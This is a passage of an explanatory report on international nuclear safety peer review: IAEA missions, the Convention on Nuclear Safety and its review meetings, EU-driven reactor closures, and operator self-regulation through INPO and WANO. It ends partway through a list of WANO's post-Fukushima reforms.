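In 2025 China invited an IAEA team of 20 senior regulators from 17 countries, including the United States and Russia, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*. This is good evidence for the precedent, because a government let officials from a strategic rival question its regulator for twelve days. Japan's regulator hosted a team in early 2026, received the report on 6 May and had published it by 13 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*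 (2026).

The IAEA's Statute obliges it to apply its safety standards to its own operations, so it has an internal regulator for radiation safety. Ten senior regulators from national authorities reviewed that office in autumn 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*.

### Whether anyone acts on the findings

The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) reports 227 Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) missions and 167 follow-ups over more than forty years. The agency analysed 35 follow-ups from 2012 to 2018 and found that plants had resolved, or were making satisfactory progress on, over 95 percent of the findings. Regulators also seem to act on IAEA recommendations. Dalton (2026) reports in *IAEA Praises Belgium's Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety* that Belgium's government and regulator had addressed the recommendations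 an IAEA team made in 2023.

These figures come from the organisation that runs the missions, and they leave out any plant that never invited a team back. They also depend on what the experts noticed. An IRRS team that visited Japan in 2007 concluded that the country's regulator was effectively independent of the officials who promoted nuclear power, though the team said the law should make this clearer. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and Japan abolished it after Fukushima because it lacked independence.

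The best example of a mission that worked is probably the one to the Kozloduy plant in Bulgaria. In June 1991, IAEA experts found its four oldest reactors in such poor condition that they called for a shutdown. Bulgaria stopped two of them for repairs, and the European Community helped pay for the work. The experts had no power to close anything, but their report made the problem hard to ignore and brought in money. A country that wants neither foreign money nor foreign approval has less reason to follow such advice.

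IRRS teams still regularly recommend more independence for regulators, and in 2024 they also found poor staff planning and weak coordination between authorities. A regulator can rewrite its own procedures, but only a government willing to give up some control can make it independent or raise its budget.

### Military sites

The IAEA's Safety Fundamentals apply to facilities "utilized for peaceful purposes". The agency's Statute is less clear about whether the standards can cover military facilities. Article III.A.6 would let a state ask the agency to apply them to any of its nuclear activities, but Article II forbids assistance that furthers a military purpose. Advice that helped a plutonium plant run more reliably might count as such assistance.

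For the most part, only national authorities oversee defence sites. Chernobyl could still improve safety at a weapons site without any foreigners visiting it. After the accident, American experts reviewed the N Reactor at Hanford, a graphite reactor that made both plutonium and electricity. The government shut it down in January 1987 and never restarted it.

In Britain, civil and military nuclear regulation are becoming harder to separate. The government has promised to merge the Ministry of Defence's nuclear safety regulator into the civil one, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). A future IRRS team would then review a single organisation that oversees both power stations and the nuclear weapons programme, and would presumably have to exclude the military part.

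The separation between civilian and military facilities is stricter for expert missions than in the notification convention, which covers plutonium reactors and submarines. Governments were willing to promise warnings of accidents involving these, but not to let foreign experts visit them. This supports the view that the rivals partitioned nuclear technology, and it makes the Chinese mission of 2025 less surprising.

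### The plants that nobody reviews

A common criticism of voluntary missions is that confident operators invite them and advertise the results, while the operators who most need them have something to hide and do not invite them. No OSART team had visited Fukushima Daiichi before 2011, although its owner had hosted teams at two other plants.

The rarity of visits and the host's control over them are a bigger problem than whole countries refusing. According to the IAEA's *40 Years of OSART*, teams had visited 37 countries by the programme's fortieth anniversary, more than now operate power reactors. But the host chooses the plant and the date, and at six to eight missions a year, the agency would need about 25 years to visit each of the world's roughly 180 plants once. Operators also review one another through their own association, WANO.

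Expert missions do not go mainly to the weakest nuclear programmes. All four full OSART missions in the year to June 2025 were in the European Union. The IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* also lists one at Novovoronezh in Russia in January 2025, but the agency's report for the year does not, so it may not have taken place. Some countries have had two full rounds of IRRS missions, and the agency has designed a narrower mission for them because another full one might find little. Some countries planning their first reactor invite a team only when they are about to build, after making many of the important decisions.

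Yukiya Amano tried to change this in June 2011. He proposed that the agency review one reactor in ten over about three years, chosen at random, so that every operator would know it might be visited. As in 1986, member states would not let the agency choose whom to inspect. They instead asked each country with nuclear power plants to voluntarily host one mission within three years.

The agency has responded to the criticism mostly by encouraging countries to host missions. It recommends an IRRS mission every ten years, offers newcomers an extra review of their early preparations, and has appealed particularly to countries that have not hosted an OSART team recently. It also points out that safety is a national responsibility. Relying on invitations has some merit because staff who fear punishment will show a visitor less, but this helps only at plants that let visitors in.

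Other governments can apply some pressure through the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose members are expected to respond to the missions' suggestions in their national reports. Thirteen members sent no report for the 2026 review, according to the Convention's *Summary Report* (2026).

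## The Convention on Nuclear Safety and review by other states

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which a conference in Vienna adopted on 17 June 1994, was the first worldwide treaty to oblige governments to run their power reactors safely. Experts had drafted the two conventions of 1986 in four weeks. Those set out a state's duties to other states once an accident has happened or looks likely, while the 1994 convention covers how each country routinely licenses, builds and runs its plants.

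### Why binding duties took until 1994

The delegates who resisted binding codes in October 1986 were defending a long tradition of national control over reactor safety. Washington (1997) recounts in *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* that rules from 1960 allowed the IAEA, under certain circumstances, to send safety inspectors to projects it supported. The agency never sent one uninvited, and in 1976 it replaced the word "inspections" in the rules with "safety missions". Governments regarded a power reactor as part of a national industry and did not want foreigners deciding whether it could run.

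Their view shifted after the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 and Western experts could look closely at the reactors there. The problem extended beyond the RBMKs to the oldest Soviet pressurised-water reactors, the VVER-440/230s. These had no strong building to hold in a radioactive release, and their emergency cooling could cope only with a small pipe break. Four of them, at Greifswald in East Germany, closed in 1990, the year of German reunification. Others kept running in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Russia. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, attributes the push for a convention largely to concern about such reactors, many of which were in countries without an effective regulator.

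In February 1990, the members of the European Community asked for a conference on nuclear safety, which met in Vienna in September 1991. A Soviet and a German official co-chaired the session on plants built to earlier standards. According to the proceedings in IAEA's *Measures to strengthen international co-operation in matters relating to nuclear safety* (1991), Hans Blix compared reactors with aircraft. Civil aviation has binding international standards because planes and crews constantly cross borders. Blix admitted that power stations are "conspicuously sedentary", but said governments might still want to make some safety rules binding. The conference found that safety should be "primarily enforced at national levels" and only cautiously recognised the potential value of a convention.

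Experts from about fifty countries then negotiated the text between May 1992 and February 1994. During the talks, GAO interviewed representatives of 24 of these countries. Twenty-one wanted general principles without international enforcement, and nearly all of them had nuclear power plants. The other three had no plants but were next to countries that did, and they wanted binding technical standards and an international regulator.

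The United States argued that detailed standards would be weakened until every country could accept them, and might commit countries to less than their own laws already required. Two of the three neighbours replied that Western plants already exceeded the proposed standards, which were meant to bring the worst reactors up to a minimum. This was a reasonable reply, since a minimum does not stop any country from doing better. But American officials also made the more practical argument that the countries with the worst reactors would probably not sign a treaty they could not comply with, and a strict treaty without those countries would have missed its purpose.

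### What the convention covers

IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) applies to "nuclear installations" (Article 3), which it defines as "any land-based civil nuclear power plant" and the fuel and waste facilities on the same site (Article 2). The word "civil" excludes reactors that make plutonium for weapons, and "land-based" excludes those in submarines and warships. The convention also excludes reprocessing plants, such as the one at Tomsk-7 where a tank exploded in April 1993, while the convention was being negotiated. By contrast, the 1986 notification convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located".

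The convention covers only civil nuclear power plants, a narrower scope than most of the negotiators wanted. Of the 24 countries GAO covered, sixteen wanted it to cover more, most often radioactive waste, and some mentioned military facilities. Seven, including the United States, wanted only civil power plants, partly because these posed the greatest risk and partly because a short list would be quicker to agree on. They prevailed by promising a separate treaty on waste. That treaty followed in 1997 and excludes military waste unless a government chooses to include it. According to NTI, an American research organisation, India objected in a formal declaration that the safety convention should also have covered military plants.

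The different scopes make sense if governments were guarding military information. A duty to notify requires nothing of a navy until one of its reactors has an accident that threatens another country, but a duty to report regularly on design, staffing and inspections would have opened the same reactor to questions every three years. Between 1986 and 1994, when relations between Moscow and Washington were at their friendliest, the exemption for weapons grew to include military reactors. This counts against the idea that openness about civilian reactors gradually spreads to military ones.

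### What states promise

The convention's duties are general but legally binding. Stoiber (1994), an American official, called the draft's obligations "comprehensive and mandatory" in *Status of the International Nuclear Safety Convention (INSC)*, a note to the US nuclear regulator. Each party must have a licensing system, inspect its plants and enforce the terms of their licences. It must also effectively separate its regulator from any body that promotes nuclear energy, and ensure that the licence holder, usually the operator, bears the prime responsibility for safety.

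Article 6 was written with Soviet-designed reactors in mind. A country had to review its existing plants as soon as possible and urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If it could not bring a plant up to the required level, it should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible. But the timing of the shutdown could take into account "the whole energy context" and the social and economic effects. A government that depended on a substandard reactor for electricity could therefore keep running it for years without clearly breaking the treaty.

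### How a review works

The tenth review meeting, in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026, is the latest. The cycle had begun with an organisational meeting in September 2024, and its steps and figures come from the summary report of the Convention on Nuclear Safety:

1. Each party had to submit a national report by 1 September 2025, going through the convention's articles and explaining how it meets them. Guidance from 1994 asks a country that has not met an obligation to admit it and describe what it plans to do.
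2. The parties read one another's reports and sent written questions by 15 December. They asked 5,481, and the countries concerned answered about 96 percent of them by the deadline of 16 March 2026. Seventy-nine questions got no answer.
3. In the first week of the meeting, the parties split into seven country groups, each mixing large and small nuclear programmes with countries that have no plants. Of the 98 parties, 79 presented their reports to their groups, and most of these took more questions. Eight others attended without presenting, and eleven stayed away.
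4. Each group agreed by consensus on short country reviews, listing good practices, areas of good performance, challenges and suggestions.
5. In the second week, all the parties met to discuss common problems and adopt a public summary report, also by consensus.

Taking part in a review involves a lot of work. ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) describes how the French regulator's staff drafted questions and comments for more than 80 countries and, with the French operators, answered more than 240 questions about France. The country group credited France with one good practice, planning ahead for the skilled workers its nuclear industry will need, and nine areas of good performance. It also listed two issues to watch: the regulator has several applications for new reactors to assess at once, and it must decide whether old reactors can run for more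 than 60 years.

As is typical of the process, neither issue is a finding that a French reactor is unsafe. Reviewers work from documents and presentations and do not visit plants, so they can notice a missing law or an understaffed regulator far more easily than a corroded pipe. Across all countries, the groups identified 229 good practices and areas of good performance, 164 challenges and 57 suggestions, fewer than one suggestion for each country that presented a report. The parties noted that the groups applied different standards.

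Participation was also uneven, though this did less damage than it might seem. Thirty-three parties asked no written questions. Thirteen sent no report, but none of them has a nuclear power plant. It matters more that China's report was among the eleven that came in late. Iran, which has a power reactor at Bushehr, has never joined. GAO's second report titled *Nuclear Safety* mentions that in 2010 Russian officials told American auditors that Moscow might make further help with the reactor conditional on Iran's joining. Iran had still not joined when the reactor started delivering electricity in 2011.

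The war in Ukraine nearly prevented the 2026 review meeting from adopting a summary report. Delegates argued at length, especially over the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant, and adopted a text only after Swiss mediation, according to *CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026), an account by ENSI, Switzerland's regulator. At the opening, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had asked the parties to take geopolitical disputes elsewhere. The meeting's president, Faizan Mansoor of Pakistan, stressed the need for a "non-political environment". Forty years after Chernobyl, officials were still working to keep reactor safety separate from the wider rivalry, and they largely succeeded. Russia, China and South Korea gave the presentations at a special session on strengthening regulators, and the United States and Ukraine also took part in the review meeting. The next review meeting is due in April 2029.

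### A treaty without inspectors

The preamble calls the treaty an "incentive Convention". It relies on reporting and peer pressure, and has no inspectors, fines or suspension of members. If two parties disagree about what it requires, they must consult at a meeting under Article 29. It provides for no arbitration or court, so it is weaker on this point than the notification convention, which has a court procedure that states can reject. Members can leave with a year's notice.

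Jankowitsch and Flakus, two IAEA officials, write in *International convention on nuclear safety* that the experts agreed on this character in October 1992 and hoped the reviews would start a process of learning. A regulator who has to explain a weakness to colleagues from a dozen countries, and again three years later, has a reason to fix it first. The regulator can also cite the treaty at home when asking a finance ministry for more inspectors. Neither effect requires threats, and sanctions for admitting a defect would give a country a strong reason to leave it out of the report.

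The US government considers the combination of peer pressure and public scrutiny an effective way to encourage compliance, but the convention provides much less public scrutiny than peer pressure. Article 27 makes the debates confidential, and countries can choose whether to publish their national reports on the IAEA's website. Only twelve had done so by the April 2026 meeting. Confidentiality probably makes officials franker with one another, but it also prevents journalists and voters from pressing for the changes that foreign experts thought necessary.

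Japan is the most troubling case. It joined the convention in 1995, and Article 8 required it to keep its regulator effectively separate from the promotion of nuclear power. But its main regulator stayed inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident. Four review meetings, held from 1999 to 2008, did not change this. The arrangement was publicly known, but Japan maintained that the separation within the ministry was sufficient, and the other parties had no means of compelling it to do more.

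Montjoie (2016), in *Treaty implementation applied to conventions on nuclear safety*, asks whether the lack of a procedure for dealing with non-compliance is a real defect or follows from the nature of nuclear safety law. If states will accept no outside authority over their reactors, the only choice is between a weak treaty and none. This argument defends the original 1994 bargain reasonably well, but it is a weaker defence of states' later choice to leave the treaty unchanged after an accident had exposed a gap.

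### The Swiss amendment

The three reactors that melted at Fukushima dated from the 1970s. Most reactors in the world were of a similar age, and the convention did not explicitly require older reactors to approach the safety of new ones. Switzerland proposed adding such a rule to Article 18, which covers design and construction. Plants would have to be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the site for a long time. Countries would also have to apply these objectives to existing plants, to identify and carry out improvements.

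In spring 2014, a two-thirds majority at the review meeting sent the proposal to a special conference. Some 72 countries attended the conference in February 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*. The European Union had adopted a similar rule for its members in July 2014, so most supporters of the amendment had already accepted such a rule themselves.

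Supporters argued that a rule covering only new plants would do nothing for decades about the reactors most likely to have the next accident. At Fukushima, the operator had put off protection against a known danger, a large tsunami, and the national regulator had allowed the delay. A binding text would give regulators something to cite when operators complained about the expense.

The United States and Russia were among the opponents, less than a year after Russia's annexation of Crimea had badly damaged relations between them. One objection was technical, since engineers can add pumps, generators and filtered vents to an old reactor but cannot easily add a new containment building or a device for catching a molten core. A duty to avoid long-term contamination might therefore have been impossible for some plants to meet, or so vague that each country would read it differently. American officials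 also pointed to the upgrades their regulator had ordered after Fukushima without a new treaty.

Opponents also objected to the procedure. An amendment takes effect only when three quarters of the parties have ratified it, and then binds only those that have. Opponents expected ratification to take many years and to leave the parties with two different sets of duties. They were probably right, but the same argument could be made against any amendment, and the parties have never amended the convention.

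The cost of upgrades presumably mattered too. The United States had about a hundred reactors, nearly all of them decades old, and Russia still had RBMKs. Supporting the amendment was cheaper for a country that had few old reactors or, like Switzerland, planned to phase them out.

The conference could legally have adopted the amendment by a two-thirds majority of all the parties. It did not try, since a rule that two of the largest nuclear countries refused to ratify would have left their reactors as they were. On 9 February 2015 the parties unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. It has three principles:

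- New plants should be designed, sited and built to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid early releases and releases large enough to require long-term protective measures.
- Countries should assess existing plants regularly throughout their lives against that objective, and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time.
- National rules should take the IAEA's safety standards into account.

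The declaration is close in substance to the Swiss proposal, but it is not binding, and the phrase "reasonably practicable" lets each country decide how much to spend on an old plant. It did add a subject for the reviews, because the parties agreed to report on how they apply it. They reaffirmed it in 2026, when the summary report found that national reports, which the countries had written themselves, "confirmed continued alignment" with its principles.

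France now tries to bring its older reactors as close as possible to the safety level of its newest design, and its country group praised the effort in 2026. This shows that the Swiss idea was workable, at least for a rich country with one large operator. But France is also bound by the European rule, so the declaration may not be the reason for the effort.

### What moved actual plants

Western governments began to act before the convention was in place. At their Munich summit in July 1992, the G7 leaders launched a programme to improve operating procedures at Soviet-designed reactors, make urgent technical repairs and strengthen regulators. In 1993 the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), founded two years earlier to help Eastern Europe move to a market economy, opened a Nuclear Safety Account to support this work. Western governments paid into the account, and the bank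 used it to give grants for equipment such as fire protection and emergency pumps. In exchange, the bank asked for promises to close the worst reactors.

Bulgaria promised in 1993 to close the four oldest reactors at Kozloduy later in the decade, once it had other sources of power. Lithuania agreed in 1994 not to replace the fuel tubes in its RBMK reactors at Ignalina. The graphite around an RBMK's tubes deforms with age until it grips them, and the operator must then replace the tubes or stop the reactor. The grants paid for real improvements, but Bulgaria missed its closure dates, and the bank had little leverage over it once the money was spent.

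The European Union had a stronger hold. All three countries in the table wanted to join it, and the Union made closure dates a condition:

| Plant | Reactors | Closed at the end of |
|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1–4, Bulgaria | Four VVER-440/230s | 2002 (two) and 2006 (two) |
| Ignalina, Lithuania | Two RBMKs | 2004 and 2009 |
| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | Two VVER-440/230s | 2006 and 2008 |

All eight reactors closed on the agreed dates, although Ignalina had supplied most of Lithuania's electricity. In a referendum in October 2008, nearly nine out of ten Lithuanian voters wanted to keep the last reactor running longer. Turnout was too low for the result to count, and the government kept to the accession treaty. The Union committed about €3.8 billion up to 2020 to help the three countries dismantle the plants and deal with the consequences of losing them.

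Requiring closure was a crude measure. By 2002 Bulgaria had upgraded Kozloduy 3 and 4 considerably, and an IAEA mission that year judged the work favourably. Bulgarians had some reason to think that the EU was no longer looking at the reactors themselves and was enforcing a political decision from the 1990s at the insistence of anti-nuclear neighbours such as Austria. Still, the accession terms changed what happened at particular plants. They led to the closure of eight reactors, while it is hard to name one that closed because of a review meeting.

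Ukraine kept Chernobyl's surviving reactors in use after 1986 because it needed the electricity. In December 1995 it agreed with the G7 and the European Commission to close the plant by 2000 in return for aid. Ukraine was not a member of the European Union, and it did not ratify the convention until 1998. The last reactor stopped on 15 December 2000.

Russia took Western equipment and advice, but nobody could offer it anything comparable to EU membership. It extended the lives of its oldest reactors and retired them on its own schedule. Seven RBMKs still run in Russia, all upgraded in light of Chernobyl (Hinderstein 2026, *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later*). Soviet engineers began the most important changes within months of the accident, years before the convention existed. They used more highly enriched fuel, put extra absorbers in the core, and altered the control rods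 so that they acted faster and no longer added to a power surge.

The pressure that closed reactors therefore depended on one side badly wanting something from the other. Rivals of similar strength seldom have that kind of leverage over each other. Washington was left with the regular reviews in its dealings with both Moscow and Beijing. The reviews probably helped regulators learn from one another and argue for money at home, but such improvements are slow and hard to trace to a meeting in Vienna.

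The one exception involved reactors that the convention did not cover because they were military. When the convention took effect in 1996, Russia still had three reactors making plutonium at Seversk and Zheleznogorsk in Siberia. They were similar in design to the RBMK, had no containment buildings, and heated nearby towns. The United States wanted them closed to stop the production of weapons material, and signed an agreement on this with Russia in 1997. It then paid for much of the coal-fired capacity that replaced their heat and electricity, and the last reactor shut down in April 2010.

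## WANO and the operators' reasons to inspect each other

The companies that run nuclear power plants began inspecting one another years before their governments agreed to review one another's regulators. Governments worried mainly about fallout, which weakens with distance. Operators had a different motive, because an accident on one continent can damage an operator's business on another.

### Three Mile Island and INPO

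In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The crew misread the instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor of the same make. The crew there stopped the leak in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

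A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, examines INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling.

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how American utilities came to regulate themselves. Before the Three Mile Island accident, each had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards they saw that an accident at one plant threatened every operator's licence, finances and public support. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had reactors of the same make shut down for changes and held up new licences for about a year. Every American utility had to pay for extra equipment and training. The accident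 also led Sweden to hold a referendum on nuclear power in 1980.

Chernobyl had similar effects from farther away. In September 1986 the governor of Massachusetts, Michael Dukakis, cited the accident when he refused to draw up evacuation plans for Seabrook, a newly built nuclear plant just across the border in New Hampshire. The dispute helped delay the plant's full licence until 1990, and its main owner went bankrupt in 1988. Although Chernobyl's fallout gave the US government little reason to fear Soviet reactors, American utilities had a strong business reason to want them run well.

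A careful operator cannot remove this risk by itself. If all reactors are equally dangerous, a company with 4 of the 104 US reactors in 2010 was 25 times as likely to see the next serious accident happen at someone else's plant as at its own. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), Bhardwaj describes AI companies as hostages of one another in the same sense.

### How INPO puts pressure on its members

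About every two years, INPO sends a team of some 20 people to each American plant for two weeks. Many of them work at other plants, so they know what to look for and can bring ideas back to their own plants. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5, which its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defines as a level at which the safety margin is "substantially reduced".

Every autumn INPO holds a conference for the utilities' chief executives. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO's president takes them into a private room and reveals every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it to the others on the spot. At the dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, the best grade. Around 2010, about 40 percent of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. The conference still takes place, and the chair of the NRC appeared on stage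 in November 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

The grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which reads the evaluation reports at INPO's office and charges plants with better grades less. It requires its customers to belong to INPO or to prove that they have equivalent oversight. If a member ignores INPO's findings, INPO can take the matter to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member, but suspension would have made insurance hard to get.

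INPO proved its influence at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep at work. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little about them, and in 1987 the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO then convened a panel of industry experts, which condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. This showed that other utilities could help bring down the management of a large company. But private pressure had failed for more than two years, and the reactors stopped only when a government agency ordered it.

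### From Paris to Moscow

After Chernobyl, American utilities wanted a worldwide organisation like INPO, and European utilities soon agreed. Senior representatives of most of the world's operators, including the Soviet ones, met in Paris in October 1987 and accepted the idea in principle. Lord Marshall, a physicist who chaired Britain's state-owned electricity company, became the first chairman of the new body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).

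WANO held its founding assembly in Moscow from 15 to 17 May 1989. That autumn, Marshall told the IAEA's General Conference that every company operating a nuclear power plant had joined, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Fifteenth Plenary Meeting* (1989). Members promised to share information about safety and about anything that went wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* reported that they also hoped to improve their industry's public image.

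The British energy minister told Parliament that the government had sent nobody to Moscow and that WANO was "independent of Government" (Hansard, 1989). That was true of WANO as an organisation but less so of its members. The British and French operators were state-owned, and the host in Moscow was the Soviet Ministry of Atomic Power. That summer the Soviet government merged this ministry with the one that built nuclear weapons, but the exchanges with Western plants continued. So WANO stayed out of weapons policy because it dealt only with running power stations, not because its members were independent of governments that had nuclear weapons.

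Despite the separation, some people also moved from military to civilian nuclear work. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and its current head, Jeff Place, began as a sailor in the US nuclear submarine force. American operators had learned much of their discipline from the navy and could teach it to Soviet crews without discussing submarines.

The US government was glad to leave much of the work to the industry. In a letter from autumn 1989, held in NRC files, an American official planning talks with Moscow wanted the main exchange on plant operation to be between INPO or the utilities and the Soviet plants' operators.

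WANO set up regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and a small coordinating office in London. Many of its programmes copied INPO's (World Nuclear News, *Two decades of WANO*), but the regional structure meant that Soviet operators did not have to work under an American head office. It also lets members change centres without leaving WANO. Ukraine's operator, for example, now works with the Paris centre (Energoatom, *Ukrainian nuclear scientists were applauded, foreign colleagues called them heroes*). A fifth centre, in Shanghai, has been in preparation since 2019.

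### What each side stood to gain and lose

Soviet operators gained access to foreign experience that had rarely been available to them. Marshall pointed out in a September 1990 speech, recorded in the IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1991), that scientists, designers and regulators had long met across borders, but that the manager of a Soviet power plant would not normally expect to visit a Western one. Soviet crews had also learned too little from one another. In 1975 a partial meltdown at an RBMK near Leningrad revealed some of the design's dangers, but the authorities kept it from most plant staff.

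Honest reports could embarrass Soviet officials and help those who wanted the RBMKs closed. WANO's confidentiality rule, which Marshall called its "golden rule", must have made joining easier for the Soviet side.

Western operators mainly wanted to prevent another Chernobyl. Italy had stopped building nuclear power plants after a referendum in 1987, and its delegate told the IAEA General Conference in 1990 that the government would dismantle two existing plants. Taking part in the inspections required staff time and travel, and it put Western operators' reputations at some risk by associating them with reactors that the public feared.

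Operators gave up little commercially by inspecting each other, because a utility in North Carolina and a power station in Ukraine sold electricity to different customers. Cooperation would have been much harder between competitors. The oil spill commission doubted that drilling companies could copy INPO exactly, partly because they might not want rivals to see their technology. WANO's founders avoided most of this problem by leaving out reactor manufacturers, who did compete.

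They also left out reactor design. This was a serious weakness, because crews could not have corrected the RBMK's control rods by sharing good habits. Soviet inspectors were in a similar position. NRC staff who joined an exchange with them around 1990 found them frustrated that they could not get known design weaknesses fixed or influence the design institutes.

### A peer review, step by step

WANO's early visits were exchanges of experience, and its first full peer review took place at the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992. Reviews were voluntary at first but are now a duty of membership. Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, explained in Nuclear Engineering International in 2014 how they work:

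1. About six months ahead, the plant sends WANO its procedures, performance figures, analyses of past events and the results of its own self-assessment. The team leader and a few others make a short preliminary visit.
2. WANO assembles a leader and up to 25 experienced people from other operators, if possible with at least one from each regional centre. The leader must have reached the level of a plant manager, and the reviewers must have at least five years in the industry.
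3. The team spends at least ten long working days on site. Reviewers watch people work, interview them, check documents and observe crews on the simulator. They compare their findings every evening or at another daily meeting.
4. They compare what they saw with WANO's performance objectives, which Kovynev likens to a description of an ideal power station. Each shortfall becomes an "area for improvement", with the supporting facts, likely causes and possible consequences.
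5. The team agrees the facts with the plant's managers and presents the main problems directly to the company's chief executive. Only the company and WANO's regional centres receive the report.
6. About two years later, a smaller team returns to see whether the problems have gone. The next full review comes after four years.

Suppose reviewers see control room staff silence the same alarm on three shifts without finding out why it sounded. A government inspector might check whether this broke a written rule. A WANO team would also ask why supervisors had stopped noticing and whether staff were ignoring other alarms. According to WANO's *Performance Objectives* (2023), the same objectives apply to every technology and culture, so reviewers compare Russian and American plants against the same objectives.

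Unlike the IAEA's missions to power plants, a WANO review is arranged with the company rather than the government, and its report is never made public.

### What confidentiality buys and costs

A shift worker who skipped a test is more likely to admit it to visitors who run a similar plant than to someone who may repeat it in public or in court. Kovynev argues that plants would tell WANO less, and less accurately, if their conversations became public. The same applies to incident reports. Marshall, WANO's chairman, said that members must tell one another about every incident immediately, frankly and in full, and that after initial hesitation the system was working well. He had an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound. News of the near miss at Davis-Besse could have saved the reactor at Three Mile Island if it had reached the crew there, whether or not the public heard about it.

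Because the reviews are confidential, people who live near a plant usually cannot find out what experts from other plants think of it. American grades occasionally leak. For example, a union official told members in a public notice that INPO had just found five strengths and two areas for improvement at their plant, which held a grade of 2 (Bradshaw 2021).

WANO's confidentiality is worst for the public in countries with weak regulators, where people most need other sources of information. In the United States, INPO informs the NRC if it finds serious problems at a plant, and the NRC inspects every plant itself and publishes its findings. WANO tells outsiders nothing about individual reviews. Where the regulator is weak, WANO's review team may be the only independent people who know that a plant is badly run, and they have promised to keep their findings confidential.

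### Evidence from visits and indicators

Marshall wanted every plant in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe to take part in at least one exchange of visits by April 1991. In 1990, without any suggestion from WANO, the Zaporizhzhia plant and Duke Power, an American utility, agreed to repeat their exchange for three months instead of two weeks, on subjects they would choose in advance.

The visits continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Hatch-Smolensk exchange* describes one in summer 1992 between a plant in the US state of Georgia and a plant with three RBMKs west of Moscow. The following year, managers from California's San Onofre plant and Russia's Balakovo plant visited each other. An American spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the purpose was to exchange technical information, not to evaluate the plant (*Russian Group Visits San Onofre Facility*).

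This is good evidence that operators in rival countries could cooperate, but it does not show how much safer their reactors became. Marshall offered a useful test in 1989, when he predicted that the IAEA's teams would find it harder and harder to spot defects in how plants were run. The teams' reports usually become public, so outsiders could in principle check his prediction.

WANO has collected performance indicators since 1990, including automatic emergency shutdowns, the readiness of safety systems and workers' radiation doses. The American figures go back further, and INPO reports that a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 percent, most plants had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' collective radiation dose had fallen by a factor of seven.

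INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. Every American operator joined at the same time, so there are no similar plants without INPO to compare. Government rules also became much stricter after Three Mile Island, and utilities replaced troublesome equipment. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters, who learned enough engineering and law to challenge particular plants.

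The indicators also measure common problems much better than rare disasters. About 100 American reactors ran for 28 years after Three Mile Island, or about 2,800 reactor-years, without a meltdown. If the chance of a meltdown were one in a thousand per reactor per year, or about one meltdown a decade nationwide, there would be about a 6 percent chance of seeing none in that time. The record is encouraging, but it cannot prove that the reactors were very safe.

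Davis-Besse showed that a plant could have a dangerous problem despite regular reviews. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking boric acid had, over years, eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO called the discovery a defining moment for the industry, blamed a weak safety culture and made every American plant study the case.

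### Fukushima and the reforms

Every operator joined WANO in 1989, so TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, had been a member for almost 22 years when the tsunami struck. In 2002 TEPCO admitted that it had falsified inspection records and concealed cracks in its reactors over many years. The case came to light because an engineer who had inspected the reactors for the American manufacturer General Electric wrote to the Japanese government. Peer review depends on what the hosts are willing to show, and a company that deceives its regulator can probably deceive visiting reviewers too.

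TEPCO was a WANO member but did not protect the plant against a large tsunami in time. Because WANO's review reports are private, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers missed the danger, considered it outside their remit, or warned the company and were ignored.

In 2011 WANO appointed a commission of 14 chief executives and senior managers from 12 countries to recommend reforms. Several of the changes that followed made WANO more like INPO:

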